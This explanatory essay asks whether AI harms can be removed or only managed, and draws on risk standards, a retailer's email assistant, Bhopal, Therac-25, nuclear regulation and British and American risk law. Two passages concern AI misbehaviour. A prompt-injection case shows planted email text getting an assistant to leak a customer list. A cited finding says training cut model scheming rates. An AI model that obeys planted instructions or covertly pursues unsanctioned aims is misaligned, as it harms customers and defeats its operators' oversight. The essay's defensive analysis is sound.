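# Can AI harms be removed, or only managed? Mitigation as risk management for language models

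## What would it mean to remove a harm, and what does mitigation do instead?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in response to text. Such models run ChatGPT, similar chatbots and many office tools. They state falsehoods fluently, follow instructions from unauthorized people, and sometimes supply knowledge that helps someone do damage. Developers and the companies that use the models respond with mitigations, which are measures that lower the probability or severity of a harm. Some mitigations aim to make a failure impossible. Others assume that failures will happen, and aim to find where they arise and limit how often they occur and how much damage they do. Which aim is realistic depends on the failure and on what people mean by removing a harm.

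### Harm, hazard and risk

The usual definitions of harm and risk come from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide by two international standards bodies for people who draft safety standards. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous event is an event that can cause harm. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Residual risk is the risk that remains once risk reduction measures are in place.

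Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, apply this vocabulary to the most capable AI models. They discuss the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. They complain that AI researchers have borrowed the term from aviation and nuclear power but not the hazard analysis that a safety case is supposed to be based on.

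The definition of harm needs widening for AI because it leaves out rights. A model that sorts job applicants unfairly harms them without injuring anyone or damaging property. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the US standards agency's guidance on AI, lists threats to civil liberties and rights among the negative impacts of AI systems, and it makes sense to count those threats as harms here.

"Mitigation" is the less precise word. ISO/IEC do not define it, but they use the term "risk reduction measure" for any action that eliminates hazards or reduces risks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) uses "risk mitigation" as the equivalent of the older term "risk reduction". On this usage, elimination is the most complete kind of mitigation. But a measure can eliminate one stated hazard, or one path from a hazard to a harm, and leave every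 other hazard in the product unchanged.

### From model to product

A language model learns from examples rather than following rules written by programmers, which matters a good deal when trying to remove a fault. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the training process in stages. A model is a network of simple processing units, joined by connections whose strengths are called weights. During pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. This takes weeks or months and uses at least tens of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model by training it on chosen examples, rewarding outputs that people prefer and penalising those they do not.

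A programmer who finds a bug in a payroll program can usually locate the faulty lines and rewrite them. A false sentence from a language model can't be traced to faulty lines in this way. The same weights also produce the model's true sentences, and researchers still have a poor understanding of how these models work internally.

Customers use a system built around a model. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and content processing. A company building such a system typically writes standing instructions for the model, adds filters that block harmful inputs or outputs, and connects tools that let the model search files or send messages. If the product has enough tools and runs with little supervision, the industry calls it an AI agent. Often one firm trains the model and another builds the product, so the people who choose the tools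 may be unable to change the model's weights.

### An assistant that reads the mail

Suppose a retailer connects an assistant built on a language model to its inbox. The assistant reads about 2,000 e-mails a day, answers customers, opens files to look up their orders, and issues refunds. An outside developer trained the model. The retailer wrote the instructions, including its refund policy, connected the tools, and put a filter on outgoing mail.

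A failure point is a place where a failure arises or turns into harm. This assistant has many, and some are in the model. The model may invent a returns policy that the retailer never had. It may also be vulnerable to prompt injection, an attack in which a model follows instructions contained in text it was given as data. For example, a customer's e-mail could tell the assistant to send over the customer list, and the assistant could do so.

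Other failure points are in the system around the model. The file tool can open personnel records, which are never needed to answer customers. The refund tool has no upper limit. The filter for card numbers misses any that the model spells out in words.

Harm can also come from how people use the system. A clerk is supposed to approve large refunds, but after two hundred correct ones she approves the next without reading it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this tendency to trust AI output without enough scrutiny as automation bias. Customers discover that a certain kind of complaint always gets them money. The retailer did not intend that but could have foreseen it, and ISO/IEC expect designers to plan for such "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as well as for the intended use.

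Since a failure can start in one of these places and do its damage in another, we cannot tell whether the assistant is safe from the model's behaviour alone. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, argues this from system safety, the branch of engineering that studies how technical parts, people and organisations together produce accidents. He points out that airlines can cope with imperfect weather forecasts because pilots receive new measurements in flight and train for sudden changes. Conversely, a facial recognition system that works perfectly can do grave harm if the wrong people use it. Similarly, if the retailer's assistant invents a returns policy in a draft, a clerk who reads the draft can correct it in a minute, but the error may do much more harm if the draft goes straight to the customer.

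A measure can also act on different parts of a risk. According to ISO/IEC, the probability of a harm depends on people's exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm afterwards. The retailer can reduce the risk of wrongful refunds without changing the model. It can reduce exposure by allowing only e-mails from customers with a recent order to trigger a payment, hold each payment for a day so that a clerk has time to cancel it, and cap refunds at 50 euros to lower the severity.

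### Four meanings of "we removed the harm"

Now suppose that the attack with the customer list succeeds. The retailer investigates, makes some changes and announces that it has removed the problem. It could mean any of four things:

- The model can no longer produce the failure. No e-mail, however worded, will get it to treat a customer's text as a command.
- The failure can no longer reach anyone. The model may still follow the planted command, but no customer data leaves the company as a result.
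- The probability of the failure is below a stated level.
- The company no longer uses the assistant for that task.

People slide between these claims easily, and the evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in the software security organisation's catalogue of risks, describes a case similar to the retailer's assistant. A personal assistant has access to a mailbox so that it can summarise incoming e-mails, but the plugin its developer chose can also send mail. A malicious e-mail gets the model to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. One remedy is to use an extension that can only read mail. This removes the route by which the data left, but the model remains just as open to planted instructions. OWASP also separates measures that prevent this kind of problem from measures that only limit the damage,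 a distinction that is often lost when a "fix" is announced.

The remedy is narrow, because a planted instruction could still make the summary false, and the owner of the mailbox might act on it. It also works best where the task does not need the path being cut. The retailer's assistant has to send mail to answer customers, but the retailer could let it reply only to the address that wrote in and open only that customer's order file. If ordinary code enforces both limits and the model cannot change them, this closes the path by which the customer list escaped. Refunds are harder. The retailer can cap them at the price of the goods and send them only to the card that paid for the order, so that no stranger receives money. But a customer with a false story can still talk the assistant into a refund, because wrongful refunds use the same path as rightful ones.

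Conversely, a harm can still occur after a developer has eliminated one of the model failures that could cause it. Suppose a developer produced a model on which planted instructions never work. The customer list could still leak because the file tool attaches the wrong document or an employee forwards it.

A developer who claims that a harm is unlikely acknowledges that the model sometimes fails and that the failure sometimes gets through. For example, OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research reported that a training method reduced scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developers did not set, from over 10% to under 1%. Feakins and colleagues cite this result as an argument for risk reduction, and they count the remaining scheming as residual risk that the developer may accept.

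Whether a low rate is low enough depends on volume and severity. If the assistant pays a wrongful refund on one e-mail in 10,000, then at 2,000 e-mails a day the retailer should expect about one every five days. At one in a million, it should expect about one every 500 days. Either rate may be acceptable for a 40-euro refund, but even the lower one may be too high when the error leaks a medical file.

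A rate describes the mail it was measured on, and a fraudster's messages are not a random sample of that mail, because he can rewrite them until one works. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the probability that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. So the stated rate may hold for ordinary customers while the system offers almost no protection against a fraudster who keeps trying.

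The last option is withdrawal, in which the retailer takes refunds away from the assistant and gives them back to its clerks. This is the firmest guarantee of the four against wrongful payments by the assistant, and it requires no knowledge of what happens inside the model. But it removes only the assistant's share of the harm, since clerks pay wrongful refunds too. NIST observes that managing the risk of a system meant to replace human work requires a baseline for comparison, which is hard to establish. And if the clerks rely on the assistant's summaries, the model's errors can still affect their refund decisions.

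### How risk management proceeds

Risk management is a repeating cycle. Standards name the steps differently, but Ziosi and colleagues set out a common core: planning, then identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation, with monitoring and review alongside.

For the retailer, planning means deciding what the assistant is for, whom it affects and how much loss is acceptable, preferably before anyone has results to defend. The retailer then lists the hazards and failure points (identification), estimates how probable and severe each harm is (analysis), and compares those estimates with the limits it set at the start (evaluation). If a risk is too high, the retailer mitigates it and then assesses again, because the mitigation changes the system and can create new risks. ISO/IEC warn specifically against reducing one risk in a way that creates another intolerable one. For example, a filter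 that blocks every outgoing message about account details would also block the reply to a customer whose account a thief has just emptied.

The loop can end with an acceptable risk or, as Ziosi and colleagues note, with the developer halting deployment or recalling a model already on the market. Even an acceptable risk needs review, because the developer may update the model and the people sending e-mails learn what works.

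### The case for each aim

One argument for making elimination the aim is durability. ISO/IEC rank design changes above guards, and guards above warnings to users, because even well-designed guards fail, people get around them, and users ignore instructions. For example, a model with no send function cannot send a message it shouldn't, whatever the e-mail contains. Feakins and colleagues likewise call eliminating hazards the first line of defence.

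Deciding whether to accept the risk that remains is also a moral matter, because the risk's owner makes the decision but other people often bear the risk. NIST acknowledges that residual risk directly affects end users and communities. In the example, a manager accepts the chance of a leak of customers' data.

The opposing view is that total elimination is the wrong target for most products. NIST says that trying to eliminate negative risk entirely can be counterproductive, because "not all incidents and failures can be eliminated" and unrealistic expectations waste scarce resources. For example, a retailer that spent six months trying to stop its assistant from ever misstating a delivery date, but set no limit on refunds, would be putting its effort in the wrong place. ISO/IEC goes further and calls it a misunderstanding to take "safe" to mean protected from all hazards. It holds that every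 product carries some residual risk, and it defines safety as the absence of intolerable risk.

These positions are closer than they look. Feakins and colleagues grant that developers may be unable to remove some hazards from such complex systems, and that some risks will always remain. NIST wants development and deployment to stop where the risk is unacceptable, until someone can manage it sufficiently. The main disagreement is over how much remaining risk is tolerable, and who decides, when people want a use whose hazards nobody knows how to remove. British safety law applies the principle of "as low as reasonably practicable", under which the owner of a risk keeps reducing it until the burden of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. But applying that principle requires some estimate of the risk, and for language models the estimates are often poor. The *International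 AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that current techniques can lower failure rates, but not to the level that many high-stakes settings require.

Dobbe writes that mitigation "inherently means that we accept that certain risks are going to remain". Taken literally, this is too strong, since the engineers' definition of risk reduction includes elimination, but it fairly describes the measures that developers add to a finished model. Dobbe holds that nobody can rule out unsafe outputs at the level of the model, and he sees two honest ways to proceed. One is to find acceptable ways of working with the unsafe outputs, by making sure they do no damage further along. The other is to establish that the outputs are fundamentally unsafe and reconsider the use. The retailer might well choose differently for different tasks, because a clerk can correct an invented delivery date in a draft, but nobody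 can call back a customer list once it has been disclosed.

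## When have engineers removed a hazard, and when have they only controlled it?

Chemical engineers had to choose between removing hazards and managing them long before AI developers did. One of them, Trevor Kletz, gives a small example in *Inherently Safer Plants*. Some plants purify helium by passing it over a bed of very cold carbon, which traps the impurities. If the helium contains more oxygen than nitrogen, the carbon takes up mostly oxygen, and the mixture can explode. The owner could control the hazard by installing a sensor that stops the flow when it detects oxygen, or by putting up a notice telling staff to test each delivery. Kletz would instead remove it by replacing the carbon with silica gel, which is less efficient but cannot burn, so the bed can't explode in this way however much oxygen gets in.

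### Design first, then guards, then warnings

These options match ISO/IEC's ranking of design changes, guards and warnings, often called the three-step method. The first step, inherently safe design, means changing the product or the way it operates to eliminate hazards or reduce risks, as the silica gel does. If design cannot reasonably remove the hazard or reduce the risk enough, the designer must add guards, such as the oxygen sensor. Information for users, such as the notice, is no substitute for either.

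The helium plant shows why design comes first. The sensor helps only if it works, the valve closes, and nobody has bypassed the sensor after too many false alarms. The notice helps only if the person on shift reads and follows it every time. The silica gel depends on none of this, although someone could still refill the bed with carbon by mistake.

Kletz also distinguishes inherent safety from passive safety, which people easily confuse with it. A water spray is an active protection, because someone or something has to turn it on. Fire insulation is passive because it works without anyone acting, but it can fall off, or a maintenance crew may remove it and forget to replace it. A material that does not burn is inherently safer because it removes the possibility of fire. Passive features can also disappear without anyone noticing. Kletz mentions a plant that copied an older one in every respect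 except that its floors were 10 feet apart instead of 8. The extra height stopped a natural convection flow, which made the new plant less efficient. If the older plant had relied on that flow for emergency cooling, the copy would have lost a protection.

Engineers usually say "inherently safer" rather than "inherently safe", because many of these changes shrink a hazard without removing it. Kletz became interested in the subject after a 1974 explosion at Flixborough, England, where flammable vapour escaped from a chemical plant. Plants of that type held large amounts of hot liquid under pressure, mainly because each pass through the reactor converted only a little of it and the rest had to go through again. According to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2012), he set out his approach in a 1977 lecture, "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak".

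Engineers can use less of a dangerous material, replace it with a safer one, use it in a less dangerous form, or simplify the plant so that fewer things can go wrong. Replacement can remove a hazard outright, as the silica gel did, but using less usually can't. A reactor built as a long thin tube still contains dangerous liquid, but its width limits how fast the liquid can leak, and an operator can stop the leak by closing a valve. AIChE gives dynamite as an early example of using a less dangerous form. Alfred Nobel made nitroglycerine safer to handle by soaking it into an inert material, but the product was still an explosive.

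### Bhopal: a stock that the plant did not need

Union Carbide's Indian subsidiary made the insecticide carbaryl at Bhopal, in central India. One of the ingredients was methyl isocyanate (MIC), a toxic liquid that evaporates easily and gives off heat when it reacts with water. According to ARIA's *Release of toxic gases in a pesticide plant* (2014), a French government accident file, the plant began making its own MIC in 1980 instead of bringing in materials by lorry or rail. That reduced the danger on the roads but put MIC production beside a crowded residential area.

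On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into an MIC storage tank. The National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012) describes how the plant's safeguards failed. The plant had moved the tank's refrigeration, which would have slowed the reaction, to another area. The scrubber, which should have neutralised escaping vapour, was not running, and the flare tower, which should have burnt it, was out of service because of corroded pipes. The emergency water curtain was too small for the release and probably weakened by corrosion. More than 40 tons of MIC escaped. The gas reportedly killed close to 3,800 people immediately, and thousands more suffered lasting disability or died early.

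The protection failures at Bhopal had common causes. The National Research Council points to poor maintenance, reduced staffing, high turnover, and managers who did not respond to safety concerns that inspectors had raised. If four protections were each out of action 10% of the time and failed independently, all four would be out together only 0.01% of the time. But bad management can disable every protection in a plant at once, while the stored chemical remains just as toxic.

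Kletz questioned why the tank was there. MIC was an intermediate, a chemical the plant made only to turn into something else, and he considered storing it convenient but not essential. According to a passage carried by Chemical Processing's *Fast Facts Podcast*, a plant that used MIC as fast as it made it could have leaked at most a few kilograms, from a broken pipe.

DuPont soon showed that this was practical, at least for its own products. It had been buying MIC from Union Carbide's sister plant in Institute, West Virginia, but lost that supply after Bhopal. In 1985 it developed a process that produces MIC as a gas and feeds it almost immediately into the next reaction. According to the National Research Council report, DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, stored no MIC and had only a few pounds in the process at any time. A pipe there could still leak, but the plant did not have enough MIC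 to cause a disaster on the scale of Bhopal.

Union Carbide had a way to make carbaryl without MIC. The Institute plant did so from 1961 to 1977, reacting 1-naphthol with phosgene and then adding methylamine. The company switched to MIC in 1978 because the old process corroded equipment, produced a lot of waste and gave a lower yield (86%, against 92% with MIC). New American laws on air and water pollution also encouraged the switch, so rules that reduced some hazards helped to introduce others. The old process was hazardous too, because phosgene is a poison gas. The switch did not remove that hazard, since Union Carbide also needed phosgene to make MIC.

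Reducing the stock at Institute was harder than Kletz's slogan suggests. The plant made MIC more or less continuously, but some of its pesticide lines ran for only four or five months a year, so it kept a stock to supply them. At its peak the plant stored up to a million pounds, and by 2008 the limit was about 200,000. A smaller stock reduces the size of the worst possible leak, but it also means stopping and starting the equipment more often, which is when accidents are most likely. An explosion at Institute in 2008 happened during a start-up.

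Rhône-Poulenc, which owned the Institute plant for a time, considered giving each of four pesticide lines its own small MIC unit. Each unit would have held less MIC, but an accident could have happened in four times as many places, and the company dropped the plan. DuPont's process did not fit well either. Its MIC was less pure, and aldicarb, one of the pesticides made at Institute, needed very pure MIC to form granules that did not shed toxic dust. Making the factory safer might therefore have put the people spreading the product on fields at greater risk. A changed process could also have required a long review by the US Environmental Protection Agency, and this gave the existing process an advantage unrelated to safety.

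Bayer, the last owner, planned to cut the MIC stock at Institute to 40,000 pounds but eventually gave up making MIC there. The pesticide aldicarb was losing its registration, and local residents had gone to court to keep production from restarting. Abandoning the process removed the hazard from the site more completely than any redesign the owners had studied. The National Research Council noted that abandoning such pesticides might cause problems elsewhere, such as lost crops and higher food prices.

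Companies also pass over safer designs for commercial reasons. Kletz describes Higee, a compact rotating device that could replace tall distillation columns, hold much less liquid and halve the cost of the distillation equipment. Few companies bought it. Managers doubted that rotating equipment would be reliable, and distillation was such a small part of a project's total cost that the saving did not seem worth the risk of a delay.

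### Therac-25: fixing one bug and leaving another

The Therac-25, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with radiation. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) examined six cases between 1985 and 1987 in which patients received massive overdoses.

For electron treatment, the machine sent a weak beam of electrons into the patient. For X-ray treatment, it fired a beam about 100 times as strong at a metal target, which converted it into X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. The main hazard was that the strong beam could reach the patient with no target in the way.

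An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. An interlock stops a machine from operating unless some condition holds, as when a microwave oven switches off if someone opens the door. For the Therac-25, AECL relied more on software to check the machine's state and chose not to duplicate all of the older hardware protections. In its safety analysis, AECL left out programming errors, yet put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion.

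After a Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave a patient an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in 1985, engineers at its manufacturer, AECL, could not reproduce the failure. They suspected a switch that detected the turntable's position and redesigned that part of the system. They claimed that the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer, but more patients received overdoses.

In 1986 a hospital in Tyler, Texas, had two fatal accidents. An operator typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, then moved the cursor back up the screen and corrected the mistake. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software could miss a correction made during that time. The screen then showed the right treatment while the machine was set up wrongly. The machine paused with the message "Malfunction 54", which the operator's manual did not explain. Operators saw harmless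 pauses so often that they routinely pressed the key to proceed, and the operator did so in the first accident. AECL first responded by telling hospitals to take the cap off the cursor key and tape the switch so that nobody could use it.

In January 1987, another patient suffered a fatal overdose in Yakima, Washington, because of an unrelated error. During set-up, the software repeatedly added one to a counter, and it checked the turntable's position only if the counter was not zero. The counter could hold no number above 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the software skipped the check. If the operator pressed the "set" button at that moment, the beam could come on with the turntable in the wrong place. Disabling the cursor key had not prevented this, and correcting the software's handling of edits would not have either.

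The Therac-20 also contained the Tyler error. At one teaching centre, students who entered treatments in unusual ways kept blowing the machine's fuses. Nobody received an overdose, because the hardware stopped the beam. AECL eventually corrected the Therac-25's software and added independent hardware protections.

These interlocks are guards in ISO/IEC's ranking. AECL could not remove the strong beam, because X-ray treatment needs it. But a working interlock prevents a software error from causing an overdose even if nobody has found the error, whereas correcting a bug prevents only the overdoses that bug would cause. Dobbe describes what Leveson, in her later books, calls the "curse of flexibility". Physical materials don't limit software, so engineers tend to answer each new problem by adding another layer of code, until nobody fully understands what the software should or should not do.

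### Reliable parts and safe systems

Leveson concludes from accidents like these that reliability and safety are different properties. A component is reliable if it consistently does what its designers specified, while a system is safe if its machines, software and people together do not cause unacceptable harm. Dobbe reports Leveson's view that reliability was a good proxy for safety when most accidents began with a broken part, but no longer is.

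The two Therac machines illustrate both halves of her point. The Therac-20 had faulty software, but the system stayed safe because the hardware caught the error. With the Therac-25, a patient could die without any component failing. The computer at Yakima followed its program exactly, including when the counter returned to zero. The machine in Tyler had treated more than 500 patients over two years before its first accident, but ISO/IEC warn that a lack of past accidents does not necessarily imply a low risk.

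The two aims can also conflict. A radiation machine that stops whenever two of its readings disagree will interrupt many treatments that would have gone well. A hospital manager may consider the machine unreliable, and the supplier may respond by making the pauses easier to override. The Therac-25's operators could dismiss many of its pauses with a single key.

Reliability still matters, in AI models as elsewhere. If a product passes a model's answers to users unchecked, the model's errors reach them too, and reducing those errors is one of the few ways to make the product safer.

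### What nuclear regulators mean by "practically eliminated"

Nuclear engineers cannot remove the hazard of radioactive material, because a power reactor produces it whenever it runs. The reactor is still dangerous after it is switched off. Kletz notes that radioactive decay goes on producing heat, usually at about 6% of full power, and that most water-cooled reactors need pumps to carry the heat away. Some newer designs can carry it away by natural convection, which makes a pump failure much less dangerous but doesn't remove the radioactive material.

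The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which publishes safety standards for its member states, aims to eliminate the worst accidents rather than the hazard itself. Its design standard, *Safety of Nuclear Power Plants* (2016), requires designers to "practically eliminate" conditions that could lead to a large release of radioactive material, or to a release too early for the authorities to protect people nearby. A condition counts as practically eliminated if it is physically impossible, or if the designer can show with a high level of confidence that it is extremely unlikely.

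In a severe accident at a nuclear plant, overheated fuel rods can react with steam and produce hydrogen, which may explode and breach the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor. Some plants remove this hazard by filling the containment with nitrogen, which leaves the hydrogen too little oxygen to burn as long as the nitrogen stays in and air stays out. Engineers have no similar way to remove the risk that the steel vessel holding the reactor core will rupture. Steel can crack, and no safety system could cope with a sudden rupture. Designers have to argue that a rupture is extremely unlikely, based on the choice of steel, checks during manufacture and repeated inspections over the life of the plant.

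So "practically eliminated" can describe a residual risk. A critic could fairly call the phrase misleading, since many people who hear it will assume that the accident cannot happen. Its best defence is the requirement for high confidence. IAEA guidance does not let designers rely on a low calculated probability alone. They must also explain which features of the plant prevent the accident. AECL's analysis would have failed this test badly. One in 100 billion is "extremely unlikely", but the analysis left out the programming errors that later killed people.

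### What made elimination possible

In the successful cases, engineers knew what the hazard was, although they often did not know what would trigger it. A plant that fills its purifier with silica gel doesn't have to predict how oxygen might get into the helium. The designers of the Therac-20 only had to identify the dangerous state, a strong beam with no target in place, and build something to prevent it, so they did not have to find the editing error. AECL instead looked for individual causes, and in practice it found them one at a time, after accidents.

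This is encouraging for people who work with systems they cannot fully understand, including language models. But engineers must first identify the dangerous state through hazard analysis, and it must be one that a device can detect or a design can exclude. Advice that will mislead a particular customer is harder to define and detect than a turntable in the wrong position.

Engineers also need a boundary that they can enforce. At La Porte, the boundary was the amount of MIC in the pipes, and it held even when operators weren't paying attention. At Bhopal, the boundary was equipment that managers could move, switch off or leave to corrode. Programmers can build firm boundaries into software too, for example by writing database queries with fixed slots for a user's text, so that the database never treats the text as a command. The Therac-25's turntable check was also a software boundary, but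 it depended on a counter that the same program kept changing.

Finally, removing a hazard requires a substitute that does the job well enough. Silica gel was good enough for helium. DuPont's gas process suited its own pesticides but not aldicarb. Cancer patients needed X-rays, and no weaker beam would have produced enough of them, so engineers could do no better than a good guard. Substitutes also need their own hazard analysis. Manufacturers can now harden some coatings with ultraviolet light or electron beams, which eliminates flammable and toxic solvents but introduces radiation that can injure people in the wrong place. Kletz still considers this a significant gain in safety, but he warns against assuming that inherently safer design makes a process completely safe.

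For a language model, the closest thing to removing the hazard is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. Feakins and colleagues doubt that developers can do this completely for knowledge about weapons of mass destruction, because the datasets are so large. For many safety-critical uses, Dobbe suggests the more drastic step of replacing the general-purpose model with a simpler one that engineers can analyse. The user would lose much of the general-purpose model's flexibility, but some tasks don't need it. For example, a hospital that only needs to sort letters by department could probably do without it.

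## How have regulators decided how much risk may remain?

When engineers cannot remove a hazard, somebody has to decide how much risk may remain, and lawmakers have done this in different ways. British law takes account of cost but gives safety extra weight. American food law bans additives that cause cancer, however small the risk. European law allows some risk to remain in a medical device if patients benefit enough.

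### Britain: reduce the risk until the cost is grossly disproportionate

The British test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner who died when an underground roadway gave way. The law required mine owners to make the roof and sides of every roadway secure, unless they could prove that this was not "reasonably practicable". Lord Justice Asquith explained that an owner had to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and would escape liability only by proving that these were grossly disproportionate to the risk. The Coal Board lost. It had to shore up only the roadways that needed it, but it had never made this comparison to find out which those were.

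The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, applies the same test when it asks whether a risk is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. It also sorts risks into bands, an idea that grew out of the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, recommended in 1986 that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk, because he thought that public opinion should underlie such decisions. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extends the scheme beyond nuclear power and gives guideline figures for a person's annual risk of death:

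- **Unacceptable:** above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who bear the risk for the wider good of society. HSE would rule out the activity whatever its benefits, unless someone can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to keep it.
- **Tolerable:** between those limits and 1 in a million. The activity may continue if its owner keeps the risk ALARP and reviews it periodically.
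- **Broadly acceptable:** below 1 in a million. HSE would not usually ask for more, although the owner must still take any further measure that is reasonably practicable.

For comparison, about 1 in 16,800 people in the UK died in a road accident in 1999. A risk is "tolerable" if society is willing to live with it for the sake of some benefit, provided that someone is controlling it properly. Some people may still not accept it.

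HSE has a separate limit for disasters at major industrial sites. It regards an accident that would kill 50 or more people as intolerable if it is estimated to happen more than once in 5,000 years. The limit comes from ministers' judgment that the risk from a group of industrial plants at Canvey Island, on the Thames, was just tolerable after improvements. So politicians in effect set the figure, which engineers could not have calculated.

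### Setting a measure's cost against the deaths it averts

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* works through an example of how much a company should spend to eliminate the risk of an explosion at a chemical plant. The plant will run for another 25 years, and each year it has a 1 in 100,000 chance of an explosion that would kill 20 people.

The expected number of deaths over the plant's life is 20 × 0.00001 × 25, or 0.005. HSE valued preventing a death at £1,336,800 in 2003, so preventing 0.005 deaths is worth £6,684. The explosion would also injure 340 people, 40 of them permanently, and preventing those injuries brings the total benefit to about £9,283.

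In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the company would reject any measure that cost more than this benefit. Under ALARP, it must multiply the benefit by a "disproportion factor", which for a serious explosion might be as high as 10. A factor of 10 gives a ceiling of about £93,000. Unless the company could justify a smaller factor, it would have to pay for a £50,000 measure that eliminated the risk, even though the measure costs over five times the benefit, but it could refuse one that cost £500,000.

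The value of preventing a death reflects what people will pay for small reductions in risk, not the price of a particular person's life. If 100,000 people would each pay £10 to reduce their risk of death by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay £1 million to avert one expected death. Goodfellow (2025), in *CBA to demonstrate ALARP update*, puts the current British figure at about £2 million after inflation.

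HSE has no formula for the disproportion factor, and the courts have given no authoritative guidance on what to take into account. HSE's nuclear inspectors start from rules of thumb dating from the Sizewell B inquiry: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones.

The answer is even more sensitive to the estimated probability. If the explosion were ten times as likely as the company thought, the ceiling would be about £930,000 instead of £93,000, and the £500,000 measure would no longer look too expensive. HSE warns that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more, and it expects companies to show how different inputs would change their conclusion.

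Most companies never have to do this calculation, because HSE expects them to follow established good practice as a minimum. If good practice requires a guard on a machine, the company must fit one, however briefly anyone uses the machine. It can't use a cost-benefit analysis to justify leaving the guard off unless the alternative is clearly at least as effective. But HSE recognises that new hazards may have no established good practice. Companies deploying language models are often in this position, and then have to rely more on their own estimates.

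### Does ALARP let cost decide?

One objection to ALARP is that it lets a company leave out a protection because it costs too much, and someone may die as a result. The company saves money while its workers and neighbours bear the risk. HSE accepts part of this objection, saying that a pure cost-benefit test tends to ignore people's belief that some hazards are morally unacceptable and sets no upper limit on risk.

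The usual reply is that ALARP has an upper limit. According to HSE, cost-benefit analysis cannot justify an intolerable risk. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, told companies running chemical sites to reduce such risks "almost irrespective of cost". HSE would also refuse to license a Chernobyl-type reactor in Britain, because its design allows a rise in power to cause further rises under certain conditions.

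This reply is correct but covers few cases. HSE admits that its numerical limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000, for example, about 1 in 21,000 construction workers died at work, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. Below the limit, cost is a factor in the decision, although the company must give safety extra weight and may not argue that it cannot afford to pay.

Regulators can weigh practical burdens even when they ban a substance. In 1967, Britain banned 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen that is very difficult to contain. Regulators later kept the ban because manufacturers had alternatives, so controlling the chemical would have taken disproportionate effort.

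Public concern can also lead to stricter rules than the level of risk alone would justify. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government introduced licences for companies offering such activities. The historic risk of death was low, and regulators normally reserved licensing for work such as making explosives. But the public expected a very high standard of care from people who took children on adventures.

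### The United States: no additives that cause cancer

In 1958, the US Congress passed the Delaney Clause, which bars the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from treating a food additive as safe if it causes cancer in people or animals. The FDA may not consider the dose that people actually eat, the additive's benefits or the cost of replacing it. Congress added a similar clause for colourings in 1960.

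The rule's great advantage is that the FDA needs little evidence to apply it. To estimate how many people an additive will kill, scientists usually have to extrapolate from rats given huge doses to people exposed to tiny ones, and they often disagree about how. Under the Delaney Clause, the FDA only has to establish that the additive causes cancer. A manufacturer can dispute that finding, but it cannot argue that the expected number of deaths is small enough to allow.

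The disadvantage became clearer as chemical detection improved. In the 1950s chemists could often detect a substance only at parts per million, but later instruments could detect parts per billion or less. A food that had seemed free of a carcinogen could turn out to contain a trace of it, although it was no more dangerous than before. Laboratories also tested more chemicals on animals and found more carcinogens.

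A pesticide residue on a raw crop came under a more flexible rule than the Delaney clause, but if processing concentrated it above the level allowed on the crop, the law treated it as a food additive. A pesticide could therefore be legal on tomatoes but illegal in tomato paste. The National Research Council warned in a 1987 report on this "Delaney paradox" that the clause could keep out a new pesticide with a tiny cancer risk while farmers went on using an older, more dangerous one.

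Regulators tried to read an exception for trivial risks into the law, but the courts stopped them. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), an appeals court overturned the FDA's approval of two dyes used in cosmetics. The FDA had put the lifetime cancer risk from one of them at no more than 1 in 19 billion, whereas HSE calls a risk of 1 in a million per year broadly acceptable. The Environmental Protection Agency tried to permit residues of four pesticides in processed food, arguing that their risks were trivial. In *Les v. Reilly* (1992), another appeals court rejected that attempt and held that only Congress could change the rule.

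In 1996, Congress removed pesticide residues from the Delaney Clause. The new standard requires a "reasonable certainty that no harm will result" from people's combined exposure to a pesticide, including through food and drinking water. This standard lets regulators accept a very small estimated cancer risk, but it is stricter than the law it replaced in other ways. It normally requires an extra tenfold safety margin for children and leaves much less room to excuse a risk because the pesticide is useful to farmers.

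The clause still applies to other additives and colourings. In January 2025 the FDA withdrew its approval of Red No. 3, a dye used in sweets and some medicines, because male rats given high doses had developed cancer. The agency said that the dye caused these tumours through a hormonal mechanism specific to rats, and that the evidence did not support claims that it endangered people. It had to act anyway, because the clause forbids approving a colouring that causes cancer in animals. The FDA gave food companies until January 2027 to stop using the dye.

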